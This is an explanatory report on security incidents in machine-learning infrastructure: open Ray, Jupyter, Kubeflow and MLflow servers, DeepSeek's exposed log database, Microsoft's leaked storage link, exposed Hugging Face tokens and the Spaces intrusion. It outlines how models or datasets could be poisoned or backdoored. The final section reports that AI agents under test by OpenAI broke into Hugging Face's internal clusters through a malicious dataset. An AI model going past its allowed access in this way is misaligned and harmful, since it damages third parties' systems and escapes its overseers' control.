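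The token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text in the user's home folder, and it crosses the network in readable form unless encryption is set up separately. A malicious package that searches a laptop for credentials could copy it. Tokens also don't protect old clusters that nobody upgrades.

A second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, strengthened the case for requiring a login, because it let outsiders reach Ray from inside the network boundary. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers, and *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how. A browser normally stops a web page from sending commands to programs that don't belong to the same site, but an attack called DNS rebinding gets around this. The owner of a malicious site changes the address that the site's name points to, so that it leads to the visitor's own computer. The browser then treats the visitor's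 copy of Ray as part of the malicious site. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking the label with which a browser identifies itself, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. Chrome doesn't, so this attack didn't work on Chrome users.

A developer could therefore lose control of a laptop by opening a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement. Saglam advises developers to make Ray accept connections only from the same computer. This helps against strangers on an office network, but it wouldn't stop the browser attack, because the browser is already on that computer. A token would stop it, because the malicious page can't read or guess the token. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attributes the flaw to Ray's "longstanding decision" to go without authentication.

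Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to fix it. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported the listing the next day. Saglam confirmed on Anyscale's behalf that the listing was accurate, but named no victims and didn't describe what the attackers had done with their access, so it isn't publicly known whether they reached any training systems.

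The older flaw seems to be missing from CISA's catalog. The vulnerability tracker *anyscale ray Vulnerabilities* counts only one Ray entry there, which must be the browser flaw. If the tracker is right, an organisation that patches only what CISA lists would not have been told to deal with the missing login that attackers exploited in both mining campaigns.

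## Which notebooks, trackers and databases were left open?

Like Ray, some notebooks, dashboards, experiment trackers and databases have been left open to the internet without a password. Attackers have exploited several of them, again often to mine cryptocurrency. What a visitor can do depends on the tool.

| Tool | What it usually holds | What a visitor could do without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Jupyter notebook server | Code and results, plus any files and credentials on the machine | Run any code |
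| Kubeflow dashboard | Notebooks and training jobs on a Kubernetes cluster | Start containers |
| MLflow and similar trackers | Settings, scores and model files | Read or replace runs and model files |
| TensorBoard | Charts of training runs | Read the charts |
| Log database | Records of what a service did | Read the records, and perhaps change or delete them |
| Feature database | Prepared inputs for training and predictions | Read the inputs, and perhaps change them |

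TensorBoard is the least dangerous of these because it only displays results. A competitor could learn what a team is training and how well the training is going, but couldn't use it to run a cryptocurrency miner. A feature database that accepts changes is more dangerous, because a model may train directly on its contents.

### Miners on Kubeflow

In April 2020, Microsoft's cloud security team saw the same suspicious container image start on many customers' Kubernetes clusters. The image contained a cryptocurrency miner. Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, a toolkit for running machine learning on Kubernetes, so Microsoft concluded that the attackers had got in through Kubeflow.

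According to Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020), the Kubeflow dashboard is reachable only from inside the cluster by default. Users are supposed to reach it by port forwarding, which opens a tunnel from their own computer through the cluster's control server. Some users instead put the dashboard behind a load balancer with a public address, which let anyone on the internet open it. Microsoft believes they did this for the convenience of opening the dashboard directly.

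Microsoft demonstrated two ways to get from the dashboard to a running miner. Kubeflow lets a user choose the container image for a new notebook server and doesn't check that the image contains a notebook, so an attacker can supply a miner instead. An attacker can also run Python in an ordinary notebook to start more containers, which the notebook's account is allowed to do by default within the same section of the cluster. Microsoft's summary of the campaign suggests that the attackers used the second method.

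Microsoft reported that the campaign affected "tens" of clusters. A Security Magazine article gives both "thousands" and "tens." The larger number may come from a misreading of Microsoft's opening sentence, where the company says it monitors thousands of clusters.

The attacks died down after Microsoft's warning in June 2020 and resumed in May 2021, according to The Record (2021). This time miners started on various clusters at the same time. Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, infers that the attackers had scanned for open dashboards in advance and kept a list. The attackers used Kubeflow's pipeline feature, which runs a series of containers as the steps of a machine learning job. On each cluster they started at least one container to mine on the CPUs and another on the GPUs.

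After the 2020 attacks, Microsoft advised customers to allow only trusted images. That would not have helped in 2021, because the attackers used genuine TensorFlow images from the official account and set them to run a cryptocurrency miner at startup. Weizman says the images were legitimate, although The Record describes the attackers' TensorFlow as a modified version. He advised customers to inspect each TensorFlow container's startup command. He did not say how many clusters were attacked.

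Microsoft saw the miners running on customers' clusters, so both campaigns reach level 3 (confirmed intrusion) for the use of the machines. Neither report mentions stolen training data or altered models. Someone who can start containers next to a training job may also be able to reach its files, depending on how the owner has set up the storage.

### Campaigns against Jupyter servers

An attacker who finds an open Jupyter server can easily run commands on it, because Jupyter includes a terminal. In a campaign called Qubitstrike, reported in October 2023, the attacker used this terminal to explore the system and download a script, according to Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers*. Anvilogic's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Under Threat of "Qubitstrike" Cryptojacking Campaign* reports that the attacker then installed a cryptocurrency miner and software to hide the intrusion,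 and that the malware searched for Amazon and Google cloud credentials and sent them out through the messaging service Telegram. For a training team, losing the credentials is worse than having the miner installed, because the owner can delete the miner but a cloud key may give the attacker access to the data store.

A campaign reported in early 2025 targeted Windows and Linux servers. Cado Security's *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* describes how the attacker tried a Windows installer first and, if that failed, a Linux script. The final program could mine nine cryptocurrencies. The Linux script also scheduled jobs to restart the malware, so stopping the miner would not have been enough to remove it. Cado writes that one of these jobs ran every ten minutes, but the script it published runs it hourly.

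Cado observed both mining campaigns through honeypots. The researchers could record every command, so this is good evidence of how the attackers worked, but it doesn't show how many real servers the attackers got into. Gould (2025), who also published the research on the later campaign, names no victims. An attacker who runs the same script on every open server has probably reached some that belong to real teams, but nobody has published a count.

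Attackers use open notebook servers for more than mining cryptocurrency. In the Panamorfi campaign, an attacker flooded other machines with traffic from open Jupyter servers, using a tool originally made for attacking Minecraft game servers (Vumetric, *Hackers Exploit Misconfigured Jupyter Notebooks with Repurposed Minecraft DDoS Tool*, 2024). The victims see the training team's network address, even though the team isn't the real target.

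### Logins that covered only part of the tool

Marimo, a newer Python notebook, had a login but could be entered without one, because it checked the login on other connections but not on the one that opened its terminal (The Hacker News, 2026). Its developers disclosed the flaw on 8 April 2026. The security firm Sysdig saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes later, according to Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987*, and the attacker took credentials in under three minutes. No exploit code was public at the time, but the developers' advisory named the unprotected connection, which was probably all a capable attacker needed. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, according to GCVE.

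When an administrator switched on the optional login in the experiment tracker MLflow, the older parts of the program required a password but many of the newer ones didn't. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* traces this to a function that chose the permission check for each web address. For an address it didn't recognise, the function returned nothing, and MLflow then applied no restriction.

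A stranger could therefore list, submit and cancel jobs on a server whose owner had seen a login page and reasonably thought it was protected. They could also add false traces, the records teams use to judge whether an AI application behaves correctly. This would compromise the integrity of the evidence about a model, even if the model did not change.

MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in February 2026, but the public vulnerability entry appeared only in May. CrowdSec recorded the first attack on 20 July. Over 17 days it logged 352 "signals" from 129 network addresses. These are attempts, not compromised servers, and one attacker can use many addresses. CrowdSec also reports that 79% of the attempts aimed to take over infrastructure and only 5% to steal data. I would not put much weight on these percentages, because the public exploit only requests a list of jobs, and that request looks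 the same whatever the sender plans to do next.

Attackers exploited another MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, in August. It involves webhooks, which are messages MLflow sends to a chosen web address when, for example, someone registers a new model. In the default setup, anyone who could reach the server could use MLflow's webhook test function without logging in. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, MLflow checked that the webhook's address was safe, but if the server at that address redirected it elsewhere, MLflow followed without checking the new address.

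An attacker can enter the address of their own website, which passes MLflow's check. When MLflow sends the test message, the website redirects MLflow to the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can collect its own temporary credentials. Outsiders can't reach that service, but MLflow can because it runs on the machine. MLflow then shows the attacker the reply, which may include the credentials. DNS rebinding, which made Ray vulnerable through the browser, could also get around the check.

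Arghire reports in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* that the attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its official number on 17 August. The flaw had been public since 2 August, so owners had about two weeks to notice it. CISA listed it as exploited on 19 August. The security firm watchTowr told Cyber Daily that its honeypots had recorded attempts to extract credentials (*Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow*, 2026). These reports do not identify any organisation that lost anything.

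MITRE's record lists the flaw's effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as low. Those ratings are fair for the flaw itself, which mainly lets someone read data. The bigger risk to a model is a stolen credential that gives write access to its storage, but none of the reports describes anyone using one to change what is stored.

Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes another serious MLflow flaw, in the handling of file paths, that let a visitor run code without a login. *MLflow < 3.17.0* covers a further code-execution flaw, published on 27 October 2026, and indicates that CISA had not listed it as exploited.

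### DeepSeek's log database

After the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek became famous for its R1 model in January 2025, Wiz examined the company's security from outside. Its researchers found about 30 public DeepSeek web addresses, most of them harmless. They then tried network ports other than the two that websites normally use, and "within minutes" reached a database that required no password. The database ran on ClickHouse, which is often used to store and search logs and provides a web page for typing queries.

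One table contained more than a million log entries, starting on 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys, and details of DeepSeek's internal services and folders. Wiz published its findings on Wednesday 29 January (Fortune, 2025), so the log covered about three weeks at most.

Wiz reported that a visitor had full control over the database, and might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server, depending on its settings. For ethical reasons, the researchers limited their queries to finding out what was there. The evidence is therefore level 2 (demonstrated access) for reading the logs, but only level 1 (exposure) for tampering. DeepSeek closed the database "promptly" after Wiz told it. Wiz doesn't say how many hours this took, or whether anyone else had found the database first.

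This leak came from DeepSeek's chatbot and API, and it revealed little about how the company trained its models. Wiz doesn't report finding training data, training code or weights. The exposed keys might have opened other systems, including ones used for training, but Wiz doesn't say which systems the keys were for. Changing a log entry could affect a later model only if DeepSeek trained on those logs, and there is no public evidence that it did.

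### How many are exposed?

Estimates of exposure usually come from internet-wide scans. A scanner tries to connect to huge numbers of network addresses, one port at a time. It compares any reply with known patterns, such as the title of a Jupyter login page, and records any match. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the main scanning systems so that researchers can use its data properly.

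In the newest broad count, Censys (2026) found over 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The number of exposed LiteLLM servers nearly doubled in those nine months. Censys gives no separate figures for Jupyter, Kubeflow, MLflow or TensorBoard.

The Censys total of 294,000 servers also doesn't show how many would let a stranger in, because a tool that displays a login page still counts as exposed. The security company Intruder checked this for several products. Of more than 12,000 reachable servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, only 24 had no login. Of more than 5,200 running Ollama, which runs models on a user's own machine, 1,652 had no login. Applied to the Censys total, the Open WebUI rate would mean fewer than 600 open servers, and the Ollama rate would mean over 90,000. Neither figure is a real estimate,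 but the gap between them shows that a total is of little use without knowing which tools it includes.

Duplicates can also inflate counts. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 services that connect AI systems to other tools, but these shared 8,758 addresses. Both figures are accurate, so someone who wanted a larger number could report the services. One organisation may also own many addresses, and a cloud machine may change its address between scans and be counted twice.

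Some of the exposed machines that scans find are honeypots, and good ones are hard to exclude because they are designed to look real to a scanner. Honeypots inflated the counts of exposed Ray servers, and in August 2026 Censys corrected its figures for industrial control systems after deciding that some of the hosts were probably not real devices.

Two careful scans can also produce different counts. For OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, SecurityScorecard reported 135,000 exposed instances in February 2026 and Censys confirmed 63,070 at the end of March. According to longform.social, both methods are sound, but closing OpenClaw's port removes a machine from the count even if other vulnerable services on it stay open.

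Scans also miss some open systems. A scan of ordinary web ports would not have found DeepSeek's database, and a scan from outside cannot detect a tool that is open only to an organisation's own network, although an intruder with one employee's stolen password can.

### Why do teams leave them open?

Jupyter and TensorBoard are simplest to use on one's own computer, because by default they accept connections only from the machine they run on. When the work moves to a rented GPU machine, the browser is still on the laptop and can't connect directly. Port forwarding is a safe way to connect them, but the user has to set up the tunnel and reopen it whenever the connection drops. It is easier to make the tool accept connections from anywhere and open the firewall. The Kubeflow users who chose a public load balancer similarly gave up some security for convenience.

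Defaults explain only some of the cases. Matt Muir of Cado Security, quoted in Vumetric's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers* (2023), says current versions of Jupyter require a token unless the user turns it off. An open Jupyter server therefore usually means someone switched the token off or never updated an old version. MLflow, by contrast, has no login unless the owner switches it on.

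On a shared research cluster, a tool that accepts connections "only from this computer" accepts them from everyone logged in to that computer. If 20 students in a university group use the same machine and one starts Jupyter without a token, any of the others can run code under that student's account and read or change the files it can access. If the student then opens the Jupyter server to a collaborator at another university without restricting the address, anyone on the internet can do the same.

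Many of these servers also have no clear owner. CrowdSec classed 34% of the organisations attacked through MLflow's login flaw as small offices, which it interprets as machines that someone set up for a single project. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that organisations often can't tell whether they are affected, because their inventories don't record such systems or show which ones are reachable from the internet. Cado Security recommends shutting down idle notebook servers automatically, which would at least close forgotten ones.

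## What did leaked storage links and Hugging Face tokens expose?

A leaked link or token can let strangers into a data store that normally requires a login. Researchers at Microsoft published such a link in 2020, and for almost three years anyone who found it could reach 38 terabytes of private files. In November 2023 a security firm found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens in public code, some of which gave write access to widely used models. In May 2024 Hugging Face detected an intruder in Spaces, a service where its users store keys. There is no public evidence that anyone used this access to alter an existing model, but in the first two cases a stranger could have replaced files that other people build on.

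### How one link opened a whole storage account

The link was in robust-models-transfer, a public GitHub repository run by Microsoft's AI research division. The repository accompanied a paper, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, about image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input. The paper found that these models often work better than ordinary ones for transfer learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a new task. Microsoft instructed readers to download the models from an address in Azure, its cloud service.

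That address contained a shared access signature (SAS) token. An Azure storage account has a key that gives access to everything in it. To share files without sharing the key, the owner specifies which files the recipient can reach, what they can do with them and until when, then signs those terms with the key. This produces a long web address that works for anyone who has it. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a link can cover one file or the whole account, allow only reading or full control, and last forever.

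The researchers' link gave full control over the whole storage account. Someone using it to download an image classifier could also list, copy, overwrite or delete files unrelated to the repository.

The storage account was private, so an administrator checking its settings would have seen nothing wrong. The user's browser signs this type of SAS token, and Azure keeps no record of the link, so administrators can't list such links. To cancel one, they have to replace the account key, which breaks every other link signed with it. Microsoft (2023) points out that owners can revoke SAS links for a single container without replacing the key, but only if they have tied the links to a stored access policy, a set of rules kept on Azure's servers.

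The researchers first published a link on 20 July 2020, set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, somebody changed the expiry to 6 October 2051, 30 years away, although Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less. The expiry date is one of the signed terms, so extending it meant making a new link, and whoever did so could have narrowed the permissions at the same time.

Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days later, 1,069 days after the first link appeared. Microsoft regularly rescans its public repositories for leaked credentials, and its scanner had already detected this link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft fixed the cause of that error but doesn't say when the scanner first flagged the link.

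### From a model file to the people who download it

Full control mattered because the account held models that Microsoft was telling people to load. A hospital researcher who wants to sort X-rays, for example, might start from one of Microsoft's classifiers.

An attacker with the link could have downloaded that classifier, added code to the file, and uploaded it under its original name. The models were in pickle format, which allows added code, and the address in Microsoft's instructions would have stayed the same. When the researcher followed those instructions, the added code would have run as soon as the script loaded the model. It would have had the script's permissions, perhaps including access to the X-rays and to the credentials for the hospital's data store. The attacker could have left the weights unchanged, so the classifier would still have worked normally.

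The attacker could instead have changed the weights to plant a backdoor. A scanner that looks for malicious code in pickle files would have missed it, because no extra code would run. The backdoor might also have survived the researcher's further training, since transfer learning reuses most of what the original model learned.

Either change would have affected only people who downloaded the file after the swap. A hash of each model, published in the GitHub repository, would have let careful users detect the swap, because the link gave no access to GitHub. A read-only link would have prevented the swap, but the private files would still have leaked.

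Wiz attributes the model files to TensorFlow, probably by mistake. *robustness package*, the documentation for a library from the same research group, shows PyTorch code loading models of this kind, and PyTorch, not TensorFlow, traditionally uses pickle for its model files. The mistake would not weaken Wiz's point about malicious code.

By the four levels of evidence, this case is at level 2 (access researchers demonstrated) for reading and level 1 (exposure) for tampering, because Wiz doesn't report having written any data. Other reports about SAS links may also stop at exposure because researchers didn't test what the links allowed. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes over-permissive SAS tokens that could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows. Microsoft told Trend Micro that using a token to open somebody else's data breaks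 its bug bounty rules, and that researchers can report a suspicious link without testing it. This rule protects customers, but it also means that outsiders will often know only what a link appears to allow.

### What do Wiz and Microsoft say was in the account?

Wiz and Microsoft both published accounts on 18 September 2023, and they agree about the cause. Wiz lists backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft mentions backups of two former employees' workstations and their Teams messages with colleagues. These descriptions are compatible, because two people may well have exchanged messages with a few hundred others. But Microsoft doesn't mention the size of the exposure, the passwords and keys, or that the link allowed changes. The Record's *Microsoft accidentally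 exposed 38 terabytes of data from employee workstations* reports that Microsoft confirmed the leak of messages from hundreds of employees, but the figure comes from Wiz.

Microsoft also wrote that the exposure put "no other internal services" at risk. That is hard to reconcile with the backed-up passwords to Microsoft services, unless those passwords no longer worked. They may have stopped working because both employees had left, but Microsoft doesn't say. Two workstation backups would also rarely fill 38 terabytes, and neither company describes the rest of the data.

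Microsoft told TechTarget that its investigation "did not identify any other unintended access" (*Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data*). Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, told the outlet that practically anyone could have found and exploited the link.

The value of Microsoft's answer depends on what records it had. Azure logs the use of SAS links only if the storage account's owner turns logging on and pays for it by number of requests. Otherwise, Azure keeps summary figures for up to 93 days. Microsoft hasn't said which of these it had. If it had only the summaries, they covered less than 9% of the time the link was public. An investigator who initially put the chance of outside access at 10% would lower it only to about 9% after finding nothing in them.

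Even with complete logs, intruders would be hard to tell from legitimate visitors, because everyone used the same link. Downloading a workstation backup or trying to overwrite a file would stand out, but an intruder's download of a classifier would look like anyone else's. Microsoft doesn't mention checking the models for changes.

The public link on GitHub changed on 7 July 2023. One of the project's researchers uploaded the models to Hugging Face the same day, according to the commit history of Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). Tampering with those copies would require a Hugging Face token with write access to them.

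### Lasso's search for Hugging Face tokens

Four months later, Lasso Security searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for such tokens, as Lanyado (2023) describes in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*.

Hugging Face tokens begin with a known prefix, so a pattern search finds them easily. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so Lasso added two more letters to the prefix and repeated the search for each combination, which split the results into groups small enough to read in full. Searching Hugging Face took more adjusting because its search didn't accept patterns, and a search for part of a token returned some strings that didn't match it.

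A string that looks like a token may be a made-up example or one that its owner has already cancelled. Lasso checked each string by sending it to a Hugging Face function called "whoami", which identifies a token's owner. For a working token, the reply included the owner's email address, the organisations they belonged to, and the token's permissions. Lasso could use the email address to warn the owner, but a thief could have used the same reply to decide which tokens to use first.

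The search produced 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of these tokens, 655 had write access, including 77 that could write to an organisation's repositories. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* wrongly reports the 655 tokens as 655 organisations.

The 77 tokens are the most worrying result, although they make up less than 5% of the total. They gave Lasso full access to the organisations that publish Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, families of language models with millions of downloads, whereas most personal repositories have few users. To prove they had this access, the researchers created a new model repository called "test" inside Meta's Llama organisation. Because they wrote to the account, the evidence for tampering reaches level 2, which is stronger than in the Microsoft case.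 They didn't alter any existing model, and Lanyado doesn't report that anyone else did.

Lasso could also write to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. An attacker could tamper with a dataset without using malicious code, for example by adding a few hundred documents to a large collection. A developer who downloaded it afterwards would have little reason to notice, though one who had pinned the dataset to an earlier version would keep the original.

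Lanyado's claims about theft need more caution. He writes that Lasso was able to "steal" more than 10,000 private models. The quotation marks are his, and they seem to mean that the tokens would have allowed the downloads. The post shows one such download, of a private Microsoft model.

That download exposed a mistake by Hugging Face. The company had retired an older type of token that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. It blocked these tokens in the login function of its Python library, which runs on the user's own computer. After making a small change to its copy of the library, Lasso could still use the old tokens to read from Hugging Face's servers, but not to write to them. Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it.

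Lasso warned the tokens' owners and told Hugging Face. Many owners, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, cancelled their tokens and removed them from the code on the same day. Cancelling was necessary because a token deleted from a file usually remains in the repository's history. Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token Lasso found. It also said, correctly, that the tokens leaked because users had posted them. But Lanyado argued that Hugging Face should search public code for its own tokens and cancel the ones it finds, as GitHub does with some of its tokens. He had a point, because the company can run one search for all its users instead of relying on each of them never to post a token.

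Lasso doesn't report how long the tokens had been public before November 2023. It's also not known whether anyone else had found them. Hugging Face could have checked its records for unusual activity under each token, but hasn't published any such check.

### The 2024 intrusion into Spaces

A Space is a small web application that Hugging Face hosts, usually to demonstrate a model. Many Spaces need credentials to work. For example, a demo of an unreleased model needs a Hugging Face token to load it, and a demo that sends questions to another company's model needs that company's API key. Users can keep these credentials out of the Space's code by storing them as secrets, which Hugging Face passes to the running application as environment variables.

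On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week. It also had "suspicions that a subset of Spaces' secrets" had been accessed. The intrusion is therefore confirmed (level 3), but the theft of secrets is only suspected. Some later descriptions present the exposure of tokens and API keys as fact, including the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024).

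Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens that users had stored as secrets, and emailed the affected users. It couldn't do the same for keys issued by other companies, so it advised users to replace any key or token. It also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police and data protection authorities.

Within days, the company had removed organisation tokens completely, which made it easier to trace an action to a person. It had also begun protecting secrets with a key management service, which stores encryption keys separately from the data they protect, and improved its ability to find and cancel leaked tokens, as Lanyado had asked six months earlier. It promised to retire the "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future", once the newer fine-grained tokens could do everything the old ones could.

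The notice doesn't explain how the intruder got in, how many users were affected or whether anyone used any stolen secrets. Hugging Face hadn't replied to questions when TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* appeared, and ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* also reported that the number of victims was unconfirmed. The notice doesn't mention tampering either. After the July 2026 intrusion, by contrast, Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that the attacker had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

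The attackers may have used publicly known flaws in Gradio, Hugging Face's framework for building demos, which many Spaces use. In December 2023 the security firm Horizon3.ai reported two flaws that let a visitor read files on a Gradio server, including the environment variables that hold a Space's secrets. Hugging Face fixed Gradio within days. But Horizon3.ai's Naveen Sunkavally explains in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024) that a Space normally keeps the version of Gradio it started with until its owner updates it. Two days after the announcement, he restarted a test Space he had built in December and found that the old attack still worked. A substantial portion of the other Spaces he checked were also out of date.

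Sunkavally writes that he has "no idea" whether the intruder used this method. The method fits the facts only moderately well, because the flaws expose the secrets of one Space at a time, whereas Hugging Face described access to the platform. An attacker could still have worked through many Spaces in turn. His test does show a limit to the repairs. A key management service protects the stored copy of a secret, but the application still has to receive the secret in readable form, and a flaw in the application can leak it again. An owner who replaced every key but left an old version of Gradio running would have exposed the new keys in the same way.

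Over the following week, Hugging Face added firewall rules against these attacks, emailed the owners of outdated Spaces and marked old versions of Gradio in its interface. Sunkavally expected attackers to get around the firewall eventually. In July 2024, Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) reported that a four-week security review had found 27 issues in Gradio. Eight were high severity, and one of those could leak files. Trail of Bits doesn't link any of the issues to the intrusion.

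### How often do AI companies leak secrets?

Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, found verified credential leaks on GitHub at 65% of the companies it examined from the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Wiz excluded the few companies not on GitHub, so the figure represents roughly 30 companies.

Wiz searched more widely than an ordinary scanner, examining old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories and the logs of automated jobs. It also searched the personal repositories of people who worked for each company. One company with no public repositories had leaked a secret this way. Among the companies without a leak, the one with the largest GitHub presence had 60 public repositories, so even a firm that publishes a lot of code can avoid a leak.

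Wiz reported that a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of one company's repository gave access to about 1,000 private models. The company's employees had also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, an experiment tracker, and the keys exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz doesn't name the company because it didn't have the company's permission.

The 65% includes any company with at least one leaked key, whatever the key opens, so it isn't the share of AI companies from which an attacker could steal a model. The sample is also small and consists of famous start-ups. Wiz's finding about its warnings may be more useful to a company deciding what to fix. Almost half of them either failed to reach the affected company or got no answer, so those keys may have kept working after Wiz found them.

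GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted about 28.65 million secrets of every kind on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. GitGuardian (2026) reports that the number of public commits, the individual changes people make to code, rose by 43% in the same year. By these figures, the average commit became slightly less likely to leak a secret, although the company writes that leaked secrets are growing faster than software. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81%, much faster than the number of commits.

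GitGuardian also tested old leaks and found that 64% of the valid secrets from 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, according to a summary by daily.dev. Microsoft's link, which stayed public for almost three years, was therefore not unusually old. Revocation can be slow even after a leak is noticed. LiteLLM's master key still worked months after its team had flagged it.

### Scope, lifetime, writing and logs

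| | Microsoft's link | Tokens found by Lasso | Secrets in Spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole storage account | Usually everything the token's type let its owner reach, sometimes including an employer's repositories | Whatever each key opened, at Hugging Face or elsewhere |
| Lifetime | Public for almost three years and valid until 2051 | Time in public unknown; many owners cancelled within a day of the warning | Unknown; Hugging Face revoked some of its own tokens |
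| Write access | Full control, which Wiz doesn't report using | 655 of 1,681 tokens, demonstrated with a test repository | Unknown |
| Logs | Detailed logs only if the owner had turned them on | Changes normally appear in a repository's history; no records of token use published | Hugging Face noticed the access but published no details |

The Microsoft link was the most dangerous single credential because it gave full control, lasted a very long time, and records of it may have been very poor. The Lasso tokens put far more people at risk, because a tampered copy of Llama 2 could have reached many more developers than a tampered image classifier from a research paper.

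A change on Hugging Face would have been easier to discover, though. Its repositories keep a dated history of changes with user names, as the page for Madry Lab's models shows. If someone had used a stolen token to replace a model, the history would normally have shown a new entry under the token owner's name, and the owner might have noticed that they hadn't made it. Azure can keep old versions of a file too, but Microsoft hasn't said whether this account did. On either service, copying a private model is harder to detect than replacing it, because copying doesn't change any files.

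### What do fine-grained tokens fix?

According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a classic read token can read every repository its owner can, including private ones belonging to the owner's organisations. A fine-grained token can be limited to particular resources, such as one model.

Suppose an engineer's employer has 40 private models on Hugging Face, and the engineer writes a script that downloads one of them. If the script contains a classic read token and ends up on GitHub, a stranger can copy all 40, along with anything private in the engineer's other organisations. A token limited to the one model would expose only that model. Limiting tokens in this way would have made most of Lasso's findings much less serious.

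Limiting a token's permissions helps less when the script's job is to publish a model. The script needs permission to write to that model, so a thief who steals its token can replace the model even if the token allows nothing else. If the model has millions of downloads, this could still harm many users, even though the thief can't change the other 39 models.

Narrow permissions also don't make a token expire sooner or stop it from leaking. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a flaw in demos that people ran outside Spaces with a Hugging Face login button. A visitor who opened the login page received the server owner's token in a cookie, even though the owner hadn't posted it anywhere. A fine-grained token would have leaked in the same way, but the visitor could have done less with it.

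Users also have to choose narrow permissions. Since July 2026 they have been able to create fine-grained tokens from preset groups of permissions. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists these as Read-Only, Inference, Write, CI/CD and Full Access. The presets make setup easier, which may lead more people to pick suitable permissions, but a "fine-grained" token with full access may be as dangerous as a classic one. Azure also let users choose narrow permissions in 2020, when Microsoft's researchers could have made a read-only link to a single folder.

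Hugging Face's classic tokens were still available in August 2026, more than two years after the company promised to retire them soon. The *Hub documentation* shows that organisations accept them by default. Administrators of organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can refuse classic tokens, require approval for new fine-grained ones, and check a list of tokens for any that are too broad or haven't changed in a long time. Banning only classic tokens would still allow fine-grained tokens with full access, so the approval step and the list are more useful.

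## How did a malicious dataset lead into Hugging Face's systems?

On 11 July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems by uploading a dataset that caused a processing worker to expose its credentials. By the next day, the agents controlled machines in several of Hugging Face's internal clusters.

### Why does opening a dataset run code?

A program can read a plain table without running any code from its publisher, but much published data isn't in that form. For years, Hugging Face's `datasets` library handled such data by letting publishers include a loading script, a Python program that downloaded the raw files and turned them into rows. The script ran on the machine of whoever loaded the dataset, which carried the same risk as loading a pickle file.

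Hugging Face had the same problem on its own servers. The company previews the first rows of datasets on its website and converts many datasets to Parquet, a common format for tables. Both require opening the files, and for some datasets that meant running the script. Hugging Face disabled previews for datasets with scripts "because some people were abusing it", according to a reply on its behalf in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

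A configuration file that contains only settings can still run code if the loader evaluates templates in it. Templates are useful when, for example, a dataset has 1,000 numbered files, because the publisher can write one template and let the loader fill in the numbers. But Jinja2, a popular template language for Python, can also evaluate expressions inside a template, and without tight restrictions an expression can run any code. Jinja2 offers a sandbox to prevent this, though OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1471* (2026) describes a flaw that let template authors break out of it.

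HDF5, a format for large arrays of numbers, lets a file record that its numbers are stored somewhere else, which is useful for scientists with huge measurements. If a server doesn't check that location, a stranger's HDF5 file can point to a private file on the server, and the server will read out the private file's contents as if they were data.

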